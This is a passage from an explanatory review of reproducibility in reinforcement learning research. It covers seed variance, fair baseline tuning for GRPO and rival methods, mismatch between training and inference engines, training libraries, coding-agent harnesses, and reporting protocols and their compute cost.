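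The deficit depends on the answer limit. At 380 tokens, 73 percent of the untrained model's answers reached the limit, so every run partly learned to finish in time. With a limit of 768 tokens and a budget adjusted for it, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points.

### A gain that a higher learning rate matched

The team also studied a filter that chooses which questions to train on. In each round, the filter draws 24 candidates, predicts the model's chance of solving each, and keeps the six closest to 50 percent plus two chosen at random. Questions that the model has about a 50 percent chance of solving are the least likely to produce a group of identical rewards.

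The filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B over 54 seeds (interval 1.2 to 2.1) and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B over 60 seeds. Both gains recurred on new seeds and on 1,543 problems that no earlier study had used. Choosing at random among the same candidates did significantly worse.

Singh and colleagues then doubled the learning rate of plain GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B and compared it with the filter on 24 seeds:

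| Comparison | Difference in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Filter minus plain GRPO, both at the usual rate | +1.9 | +1.3 to +2.6 |
| Plain GRPO, doubled rate minus usual rate | +1.9 | +0.5 to +3.3 |
| Plain GRPO at the doubled rate minus filter at the usual rate | −0.03 | −1.3 to +1.2 |

Counting only answers that the model put in a box, the last difference is +0.1 points (−1.5 to +1.6).

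If the team had not tuned the baseline, it could have reported only the first row, where the filter won on 22 of 24 seeds (p < 0.00001). Another laboratory could probably have reproduced that result. The paper would have concluded that GRPO needs better questions, and more seeds would only have made that conclusion look firmer. Readers would then have built a predictor to get a gain they could have had by changing one hyperparameter.

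The usual rate passed a stability test that the team had specified in advance. A rate of 0.000003 failed that test, and a rate ten times higher than the usual one had damaged every method. The usual rate was safe but slow, which favors any method that speeds up early learning. When the team continued training to twice the token budget, the filter's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 (−0.5 to +1.6).

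Doubling the rate does not always help, however. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it lowered the accuracy of both methods by about three points, and the filter kept its lead. Starting at the doubled rate and lowering it steadily to zero worked better. With this schedule, plain GRPO scored 0.5 points below the filter at its usual rate (interval −1.2 to +0.3). The paper describes this as coming within half a point, but the filter's lead on those seeds was only about 0.8 points, so the schedule closed a little less than half of it. The interval is too wide to show whether the remaining gap is real.

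The answer checker also affected the comparison. In an earlier test on Qwen3-0.6B, the checker accepted the last number in an answer if the model had not boxed one, and some runs gradually stopped boxing their answers. Plain GRPO at the doubled rate finished 0.5 points ahead of the filter under this checker, but 6.9 points behind when only boxed answers counted. The team then retrained the models with a checker that rewarded only boxed answers. The models kept boxing their answers, and the two methods tied, as shown in the table.

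### When a higher learning rate only does harm

Gan and colleagues started from a 4-billion-parameter model that had already learned MiniWoB, a set of small browser tasks, from examples. They ran GRPO 18 times, varying the learning rate, KL penalty, seed, starting model and clipping. The supervised model solved 27 of 55 test episodes, or 49.1 percent. With no KL penalty, the results were:

| Learning rate | Success rate | Paired difference from the supervised model |
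|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 52.7% | +3.6 points (0 to +10.9) |
| 0.000005 | 49.1% | 0 |
| 0.00001 (three seeds) | 33.3% | −15.0 (−20.9 to −9.5) |
| 0.00002 (two seeds) | 0% | −49.1 (−62.7 to −36.4) |

Gan and colleagues conclude that the learning rate was the only setting that affected the success rate, and that it only ever lowered it. However, their results show that the harm from a high learning rate depended on whether anything else restrained the model. At the highest rate, adding a KL penalty restored the success rate to 49.1 percent, and warming up the learning rate and then lowering it also prevented the collapse.

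The conclusion also applies only to those 11 tasks. The team picked ten others on which the supervised model succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most likely one. On these, the same recipe raised the success rate from 20 to 42 percent (interval for the gain, 8 to 40 points). That gain is probably inflated, because the tasks were chosen from those on which the most likely actions had done badly and the 42 percent comes from the best of six configurations. However, five of the six improved the success rate by at least 12 points.

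#### An effect that belonged to a few tasks

With 25 test episodes per task instead of five, one of the low-rate runs beat the supervised model (p = 0.001). The significance test treated all 275 episodes as independent. But an agent that learns to fill in a date field will succeed in many episodes of that one task, so the episodes form 11 clusters, one per task.

Suppose 11 episodes change from failure to success and none change the other way. The exact test used here gives p = 2 × 0.5¹¹, or about 0.001. But if all 11 episodes belong to one task, they show only that the agent improved at that task. A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks accounts for this. When it draws 11 tasks with replacement, it leaves out the improved task 35 percent of the time, so its interval reaches zero.

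When Gan and colleagues grouped the episodes by task, the advantage was no longer significant. They also trained the same configuration with six seeds and got an average success rate of 49.7 percent, so they attribute the original result to a lucky training seed.

### How many training seeds?

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found the same problem after spending several weeks improving training data for models that reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to explain.

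The standard deviation was 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos aimed for 90 percent power, which raises the constant in the earlier formula for the number of runs from 16 to 21. They would have needed about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, but they did not have the resources for either. At 80 percent power, they would have needed about 8 and 30 seeds per arm.

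These runs used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so the standard deviation of 4.4 points may not carry over to GRPO. The estimate is also very rough because it comes from only three runs. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points, and detecting the 6.3-point effect could take anywhere from 3 to 400 seeds. But the scores may not be normally distributed. In the lowest-scoring run, 41 percent of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 3 and 10 percent in the other two, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation.

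Such estimates are unstable. In Chaudhry's GRPO runs, three seeds with the same model and recipe gave a standard deviation of 0.5 points on questions of mixed difficulty and 3.9 on easy ones. Pairing seeds can reduce the number needed. In Singh and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the differences between paired seeds had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so detecting the filter's 0.8-point gain would take about 24 pairs for 80 percent power and 32 for 90 percent.

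### Tuning only the rival

To test whether GRPO beats rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), Chaudhry used a design that takes less compute than tuning both methods equally but still supports a conclusion. RFT samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Chaudhry tuned RFT with a sweep of 27 runs, nine for each set of training questions, and used a single published recipe for GRPO.

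On 73 questions that the model sometimes solved, GRPO scored 77.8 percent and RFT 66.9 percent, a lead of 10.9 points (6.7 to 15.1). On easy and mixed questions, where both methods sampled the same number of answers, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points respectively. GRPO was not tuned, so the experiment would have shown little if it had lost. Since it won, poor tuning of RFT is a less likely explanation for the gap, and tuning GRPO should only widen it.

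The design has weaknesses. GRPO's recipe came from earlier work on the same kind of puzzle, so it had already had some tuning. The sweep also selected the lowest learning rate it tested for one set of questions and the largest number of training passes for another, so better values may lie outside its ranges.

RFT was also a weak baseline. It sampled all its answers once, from the untrained model, and hardly changed that model's score of 67.3. When Chaudhry let RFT draw new samples from the improving model twice during training, it closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The result shows that GRPO beats this version of RFT, but doesn't show that it beats every method that trains on correct answers.

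Smaller differences in the study are less certain. Testing the same model on another machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. RFT scored 3.7 points higher with mixed questions than with easy ones. Chaudhry treats this effect and the gain from fresh samples as only suggestive.

### Results that hold for some models and tasks

A result can hold across new seeds and under fair tuning but still fail on another model. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several surprising claims about reinforcement learning for language models: that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset, that rewards need not be very accurate, and that training only on wrong answers can match more elaborate methods. Many earlier demonstrations used Qwen models on mathematics.

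Wu and colleagues used each model's pass@k before training to measure how well it could already do a task. Many of the surprising results appeared only where the model was already strong. On harder combinations of model and task, the techniques behind those results taught the model little, while ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards still worked. A researcher who tested a technique only on tasks the model could already do well could therefore wrongly conclude that it works in general.

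A model that can already solve a task doesn't necessarily improve when trained with rewards that ignore correctness. Before reinforcement learning, Chaudhry's Qwen model could solve 98 of 100 puzzles when given 64 attempts at each. Training with random rewards lowered its ordinary score from 67.3 to 47.7 percent, and rewarding only the answer format lowered it to 63.7 percent. Each of these controls used a single seed.

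The effect of Singh and colleagues' filter also depended on which model was paired with which questions. The filter gave a significant gain in four of the five settings where the model was predicted to fail more than half of the candidate questions, and in none of the seven others. The team derived this rule from the first five settings and then made six predictions, five of which were correct. The incorrect one was a gain on Llama-3.2-1B, the only gain they predicted outside the Qwen family.

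### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

GRPO assumes that the answers used for training are sampled from the model being updated. In practice, a fast inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the answers, and a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the update. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two engines load the same weights but add numbers in different orders and at different precisions, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As a result, the training data comes from a slightly different policy than the one the algorithm is updating.

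The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. More generally, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the engines sometimes assign the highest probability to different tokens.

*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured the gap in a related kind of training, where a model learns from a teacher's judgments of the model's own answers. With vLLM in BF16, the average of log(q/p) was 0.0008 per token, where q is the inference engine's probability and p the training engine's. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, this adds up to 0.8, so the training engine typically gives the whole answer about e^(−0.8), or 45 percent, of the probability that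 the inference engine gave it.

A library can compute the denominator of the ratio r with either the training engine or the inference engine. If it uses the training engine, which also computes the numerator, r starts at exactly 1 and clipping does not account for the mismatch between the engines. If it uses the inference engine, r starts slightly above or below 1, and a few tokens may reach the clipping limit before the model has learned anything.

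One remedy is to multiply each token's contribution by p/q, its probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the inference engine. A token with a probability of 0.50 in the training engine and 0.40 in the inference engine gets a weight of 1.25, because the inference engine produces it too rarely. This corrects for how that token was sampled, but not for how the tokens before it were sampled.

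*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of the mismatch, outdated weights in the inference engine and numerical differences. The mismatch from outdated weights grows with the size of the updates, so a higher learning rate should make it worse. The numerical mismatch stays roughly constant during training. Engineers have tried to reduce the numerical mismatch by training in FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds more finely than BF16, and by computing the model's final layer in 32 bits. For mixture-of-experts models, they can record which subnetworks the inference engine used and use the same ones in training.

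Another fix is batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests an inference engine processes together. Without it, the order can change with the number of requests, so the same question can get different probabilities on a busy server and an idle one.

### Training libraries

Researchers rarely write this machinery themselves and usually rely on specialized libraries, the most popular of which include verl, TRL and OpenRLHF. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), verl works with both training engines and both inference engines named above, so if a paper names only verl, its experiments could have used any of four combinations.

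Some libraries share training code, so they are not fully independent alternatives. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026), a study of seven libraries, notes that the reinforcement learning code in Unsloth and ms-swift builds on TRL, that ART trains through Unsloth and TRL, and that rLLM trains through verl. If two groups get the same result with TRL and Unsloth, a shared error in TRL could be the reason.

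The libraries differ in speed. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) timed verl and TRL with the same 7-billion-parameter model. On one content moderation task, verl processed 4,600 tokens per second per GPU and TRL processed 1,854. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 1,500 and 730. With equal GPU-hours, a verl user could train on at least twice as much data.

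It is unknown whether the libraries also differ in accuracy. Hundal and colleagues made this kind of comparison for PPO on Atari, but nobody appears to have trained the same language model with verl, TRL and OpenRLHF under matched settings and compared the results over several seeds.

### Coding agents and their harnesses

A model repairs software through an agent harness, a program that lets it search files, edit code and run tests. An agent harness is different from a benchmark harness, which sets the tasks and scores the results. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* whether training with several agent harnesses teaches a model general skill or only familiarity with those harnesses.

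They collected 5,543 attempts at 183 programming tasks through four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They then trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on these same attempts, with the same number of updates, changing only the group used to calculate advantages. Within compared each attempt only with attempts at the same task in the same harness, while Cross pooled attempts at the task from all four harnesses.

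If four attempts at a task succeed in OpenHands and four fail in Aider, Within gives all eight an advantage of zero, while Cross gives the successes +1 and the failures −1. Cross therefore gets a learning signal from more attempts, but part of that signal reflects which harness the model used. Le and colleagues confirmed this by guessing the harness from the advantage alone. They did 4.5 percentage points better than with shuffled labels under Cross, and no better under Within.

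On 500 new tasks, reinforcement learning raised the average solve rate in the four training harnesses by 0.48 points for Within and 0.77 points for Cross. Even the larger gain could be zero, because its interval after correction for multiple comparisons is −0.21 to +1.75. In a fifth harness, not used to train either model, the solve rate changed by −0.03 points for Within and +0.13 points for Cross. Over three training seeds, Cross was 0.16 points ahead of Within in that harness (−0.41 to +0.72).

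The choice of harness affected the solve rate far more than training did. Averaged over six versions of the model, the solve rate was 2.1 percent in Aider and 9.3 percent in OpenHands, a gap of 7.1 points. Averaged over harnesses, the best and worst versions differed by only 0.9 points. A paper that tested its trained model in OpenHands but took the baseline's score from Aider could therefore report a large gain even if training had almost no effect.

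The training gains may be small partly because of how the experiment was designed. The models learned from stored attempts, whereas GRPO normally samples new ones as the model improves. Le and colleagues refreshed the data once, halfway through a Cross run, and saw no significant improvement in the unseen harness (+0.13 points, −0.85 to +1.10). They did not test continuous sampling. A model that solves fewer than one task in ten also produces few successes to learn from.

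## Surveys of published practice and tests of the remedies

To find out how often published papers neglect the effects of seeds, tuning and harnesses, researchers read many papers and count what each one reports. Experiments can show that these factors change results, but not how common the neglect is. The surveys measure omissions rather than errors, because a paper without a confidence interval may still rank two algorithms correctly. Only a rerun or a reanalysis can show how far a result was off.

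### What the surveys counted

The most detailed count covers cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents share one reward. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, annotated 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 by hand. One third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many did not report how often the agents were tested during training or on how many episodes. The number of training runs followed no standard and was usually low. Ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter, had become more common, but roughly 40 percent of the 2021 papers had none.

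The sample ends in 2022, and there appears to be no similarly broad survey from 2025 or 2026. The more recent audits are narrower. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers that treated libraries as interchangeable, and Chandak and colleagues examined seven popular papers on language models. Both looked for a particular fault, so neither shows how common faults are across the field. Patterson and colleagues end their guide with a long list of common errors, based on experience rather than a count.

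Gorsane and colleagues also compared the results that papers reported for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in their sample. Win rates on the same StarCraft maps differed widely. On one map, the game version and the length of training explained some of the gap, but scores still differed between papers that matched on both and on every other detail they reported. Gorsane and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to unreported details, though with so few runs per paper, chance could also have contributed.

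They then reanalyzed the original StarCraft experiments, whose creators had released five runs of each algorithm on 14 maps. On the full set, QMIX beat an older method called VDN. On a subset of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, the two methods tied and VDN learned faster. Six maps is a normal number for a paper in this field, so an author could have published either conclusion. The example doesn't show how often an innocent choice of maps would mislead, because it covers only one of the 3,003 ways to pick six maps from 14.

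A single detail missing from a paper can make its results hard to interpret. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to get up a hill and loses a point at every step. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on this task with episode limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shortest limit gave much better average scores and much less variation between runs, partly because a stuck agent could lose at most 200 points per episode. A reader who doesn't know the limit can't tell whether a good score is due to the algorithm or to short episodes.

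### Fresh seeds and tuned baselines

Retesting on fresh seeds after tuning has the firmest support of any remedy, because arithmetic predicts that tuning inflates scores, and experiments confirm it. Eimer and colleagues found large drops in performance between tuning seeds and new ones. Patterson and colleagues repeated a three-hyperparameter DQN sweep on Mountain Car 1,000 times, and in about 96 percent of the sweeps the winning score overstated the average performance of the best configuration.

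If a sweep picks a configuration that was merely lucky, running it with 100 new seeds will measure its performance precisely, but the narrow interval won't reflect the risk that the sweep missed a better configuration. Patterson and colleagues suggest estimating this risk from the tuning runs by resampling each configuration's runs with replacement, picking the winner, and repeating this many times to see how much the tuned score varies. This takes no extra training, but it doesn't remove the inflation that comes from picking the highest score, so an unbiased score still requires new runs.

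Direct evidence also supports tuning the baseline. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a HalfCheetah comparison of SAC and DDPG from the 2018 paper that introduced SAC, which used five runs for each algorithm. They followed the paper's text but used 30 runs. SAC's average was lower than published, and its runs varied more.

They found in the code that the agent could begin with 10,000 random actions, which the paper didn't mention. Adding this phase brought the average back to the published level. The spread stayed wider than published until they kept only the best five of 30 seeds, a practice they condemn and used only as a test. This doesn't show that the original authors selected seeds, because the shaded bands in the published chart run from the worst run to the best, and for normally distributed scores the range of 30 runs is on average about 1.8 times that of five.

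Next they gave DDPG published settings that another group had tuned, and a different kind of exploration noise. Without the random phase, DDPG was now competitive with SAC and probably better. The random phase improved both algorithms. The comparison used only one task and changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change helped DDPG most, though noise type alone made little difference in the 28-task trial described earlier. Still, together with Singh and colleagues' experiment, where a higher learning rate let plain GRPO match a new method, it shows that an untuned baseline can make a new method look like an advance in both robot control and language models.

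There is less agreement on what counts as equal tuning. Patterson and colleagues ask that algorithms be tuned over at least the same number of configurations. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and gets six values, an algorithm with two might get three values of one and two of the other. Both are then tuned over six configurations, but the second algorithm gets a coarser search of each hyperparameter.

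*Best Practices*, a guide on the website of the research group AutoML.org, advises researchers to set the limits of the hyperparameter search in advance and apply them to every method. It argues for its procedure but cites no measurement of the procedure's overall effect. The guide also recommends the group's own tuners, DEHB and SMAC, to anyone unsure which to use, although both had mixed results in the tests described earlier.

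Using one configuration across all tasks also stabilized the ranking in the simulated papers described earlier, though on only six small tasks. Researchers still disagree about whether such a ranking predicts performance on a new task.

### Two papers that report a budget

A few researchers have begun to report scores at several tuning budgets, using the bandit protocol of Jackson and colleagues. For example, two 2026 papers report such scores for goal-reaching agents, which learn from fixed datasets to reach any requested position or arrangement of objects.

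Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to their method BGP. They trained policies with 60 configurations on one dataset, in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze with spots that teleport it at random. Then they simulated a user who tests policies and keeps the best one found so far:

| Test episodes | Expected success rate | 95 percent interval |
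|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 12 to 88% |
| 5 | 71% | 30 to 88% |
| 35 | 80% | 62 to 88% |
| 200 | 84% | 67 to 88% |

In the paper's main table, the best BGP configuration in the search scores 90 percent on this dataset, and the strongest competing method scores 53 percent. Bae and colleagues conclude that an arbitrary configuration of BGP already beats carefully tuned competing methods. This is true on average, but the interval for one test extends down to 12 percent, so an unlucky user could do far worse than with the strongest competing method. There are no curves for the competing methods, so it is unclear how the methods compare at equal budgets.

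Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, drew curves for two methods, their own LAVL and the older HIQL. They trained 24 policies with each method on six datasets, and LAVL was ahead at every budget on all six. The LAVL policies covered 12 configurations and the HIQL policies only four, because LAVL has an additional smoothing penalty to tune. This difference probably doesn't explain LAVL's lead, since HIQL gained at most four points when Kang and colleagues added the penalty to it in a separate test on five datasets.

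However, the two papers' budgets aren't comparable, because Bae and colleagues count single episodes, while each test in Kang and colleagues' simulation returns a policy's average over at least 50 episodes.

Kang and colleagues also reran a rival called CGCIVL, whose published scores came from different types of policy on different tasks. When they used one type throughout, its success rate on a task with a single cube fell from 84 to 23 percent. LAVL scored 83 percent, so it loses by one point if choosing the policy type for each task counts as fair tuning, and wins by 60 if it doesn't. They tuned one of LAVL's settings for each dataset. They also tested LAVL with that setting and two others fixed at default values, which lowered its score by at most ten points on 21 of 22 datasets and by 19 points on the other.

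Both papers put the tuned scores in the main table and the budget curves in an appendix. They show that the protocol is practical for an ordinary research group, but two papers are too few to show how widely researchers have adopted it.

### Containers, shared logs and checklists

A software container packages a program together with fixed versions of its libraries. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend containers for testing language models. In reinforcement learning, a shared container would have kept all Pusher-v4 experiments on one release of the simulator. Containers don't keep the hardware the same, however, and nobody appears to have measured whether groups that share containers get more similar results than groups that don't.

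Shared run logs have already been useful, although nobody has measured their average benefit. Gorsane and colleagues could test the choice of maps only because the creators of the StarCraft benchmark had released every run, and Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's reanalysis of offline algorithms also depended on released scores.

Open RL Benchmark, which Shengyi Huang and colleagues presented in 2024, is a public collection of more than 25,000 training runs from many libraries, with a combined running time of more than eight years. The records include returns, hyperparameters, software versions and other measurements logged during training. A reader can use them to look for missing seeds, check whether a few failed runs lowered an average, or compute an interquartile mean instead. A researcher can also compare a new algorithm with the stored runs instead of training the baseline again, provided the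 task version and settings match. The logs don't include tuning done before recording began.

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reporting checklist and a policy encouraging authors to submit code. According to the NeurIPS reproducibility report from 2020, the share of accepted papers with a link to code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. Because the two measures were introduced together, the checklist may not have caused the increase. The increase also does not show that the results became more dependable.

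On the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper explains how they chose hyperparameters. They are not asked to use the same procedure for every method, so a completed checklist does not rule out uneven tuning. Bae and colleagues answer yes, and their paper does explain the choice. BGP's main scores come from the best configuration in their search, while many rivals' scores come from earlier publications.

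### A protocol and its price

Gorsane and colleagues propose a default protocol with 10 training runs per task and 32 test episodes at each evaluation. At the end, they test the best policy from training on 320 more episodes. Shared defaults make papers easier to compare, but the episode numbers come mostly from common practice, not from a power calculation.

Their method of normalising scores sets the worst algorithm in the comparison to 0 and the best to 1, so an algorithm's score depends on which others are included. If three algorithms return 70, 80 and 90, the middle one scores 0.5. If the weakest is replaced by one that returns 0, the middle one scores 0.89, although its return is still 80. Normalising against fixed reference returns avoids this.

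A single study can apply all the remedies that have measured support. Suppose a group wants to compare two algorithms on five tasks, tuning each algorithm separately for each task.

1. Before any training, write down the task versions, the search ranges, the budget, and the comparison that will decide the question.
2. Try 30 configurations of each algorithm on each task with three seeds. This takes 2 × 5 × 30 × 3 = 900 runs.
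3. Pick the configuration with the highest average for each algorithm and task, and check that its values don't lie at the edge of the ranges.
4. Train each of the ten chosen configurations with 10 fresh seeds, which adds 100 runs.
5. Report an interval for the difference on each task and for the average over tasks, and publish all 1,000 runs.

Nine tenths of the runs go into tuning. The whole study would take about four days at the speed of Reveron-Fonseca's laptop runs, or around 4,000 GPU-days if each run needed the GPU time that Agarwal and colleagues give for full-length Atari training.

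With the usual 80 percent power, the final stage can detect a true gap of about 1.3 standard deviations on a single task, or about 0.6 in the average over all five tasks if they are equally noisy. Detecting smaller gaps requires more fresh seeds rather than more tuning.

If the group can afford only 200 runs, it has to give something up:

| What to cut | Tuning runs | Final runs | What the group can still claim |
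|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the five tasks | 180 | 20 | Which algorithm is better on this one task |
| Most of the search (10 configurations, one seed) | 100 | 100 | Which is better after ten tries per task |
| Most of the search, and separate settings for each task | 100 | 100 | Which is better with one configuration for all five tasks |
| Tuning of the new algorithm (20 configurations of the baseline, one seed) | 100 | 100 | If the new algorithm wins, that it beats a lightly tuned baseline |
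| All tuning | 0 | 200 | Which is better with these published settings |

Halving the number of final seeds would not be worthwhile, because it would save only 50 of the 1,000 runs and raise the smallest gap that the study can detect on one task from 1.3 to about 2 standard deviations. A smaller search is less likely to include a good configuration. If 5 percent of configurations are good, 30 random tries include at least one of them 79 percent of the time, and 10 tries only 40 percent.

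For a general comparison, the third row is probably the best trade-off. It uses the same runs as the second, but the group averages each configuration's normalised scores over five tasks before choosing, so one lucky run has less influence. The fourth row suits a group that expects its algorithm to win clearly. Patterson and colleagues recommend a deliberate handicap of this kind when a fair comparison would take too much compute, and Chaudhry used one to compare GRPO with rejection sampling.

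### What the experiment manager should record

Another group can repeat the study only if the experiment manager has saved more than the winning configuration and its scores. It should record:

- the exact code version, the launch command, and every setting, including defaults that nobody changed;
- the search ranges, the tuner and its own settings, and the score of every configuration on every tuning seed;
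- the task version and its options, the wrappers, the episode limit, and the releases of the simulator and libraries;
- the GPU model, the number of parallel environments, and any limit on running time;
- the rule for choosing the final policy, the interval between tests, and the return of each test episode;
- every run that crashed, restarted or stopped early, with the reason;
- the total computation, including abandoned searches.

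Patterson and colleagues describe a comparison between two agents, one of which has an extra part in its network. If a single generator supplies all the random numbers, the larger network draws more of them during initialization, so the two agents begin in different places even though both runs use seed 0. Separate generators for the network and the environment prevent this. The experiment manager should save both seeds so that another group can recreate the paired runs.

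For a language model, the list also has to include the prompt template, sampling settings, token limit, answer extractor, and both the software used to generate the answers and the software used to train on them.

### The objection from cost

A company with a large cluster can routinely do a study of 1,000 runs, but many students lack the compute. If reviewers demanded such a study for every paper, small groups would publish less. Exploratory work would also slow down, because most new ideas fail and a quick, rough answer is often more useful than a precise one a month later.

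Patterson and colleagues reply that a laboratory that can afford only one rat has to do different research. That research can still be important. Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem from 1995, showed that a standard learning rule can diverge, and researchers still test new algorithms on it. Patterson and colleagues also accept few or no baselines in demonstrations, which show that something is possible without ranking anything.

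This reply protects the quality of the evidence, but it doesn't make access equal. Questions about large models or long training would still be open only to groups that can pay to study them. Patterson and colleagues complain that reviewers dismiss small environments as too easy and expect gains on popular benchmarks, so a small group that follows the advice about the rat may have trouble publishing.

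Gorsane and colleagues recommend 2 million training steps for algorithms that reuse stored experience, partly to limit the computation required so that more groups can take part. Recent papers often train for much longer. The drawback of shorter runs is that the ranking of algorithms can change with the length of training.

Loose protocols also favor well-funded groups. When papers report the best score from a search of any size, the group with the largest search gains the most. Fresh seeds and a stated search budget limit or expose that advantage, so stricter rules help smaller groups in this respect.

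Exploratory work doesn't need the full protocol either. A researcher can try ideas with one or two seeds and uneven tuning, as long as they use the results only to decide what to test next. Claiming that an idea works takes more runs. In the study above, a final check of two chosen configurations on one task takes 20.
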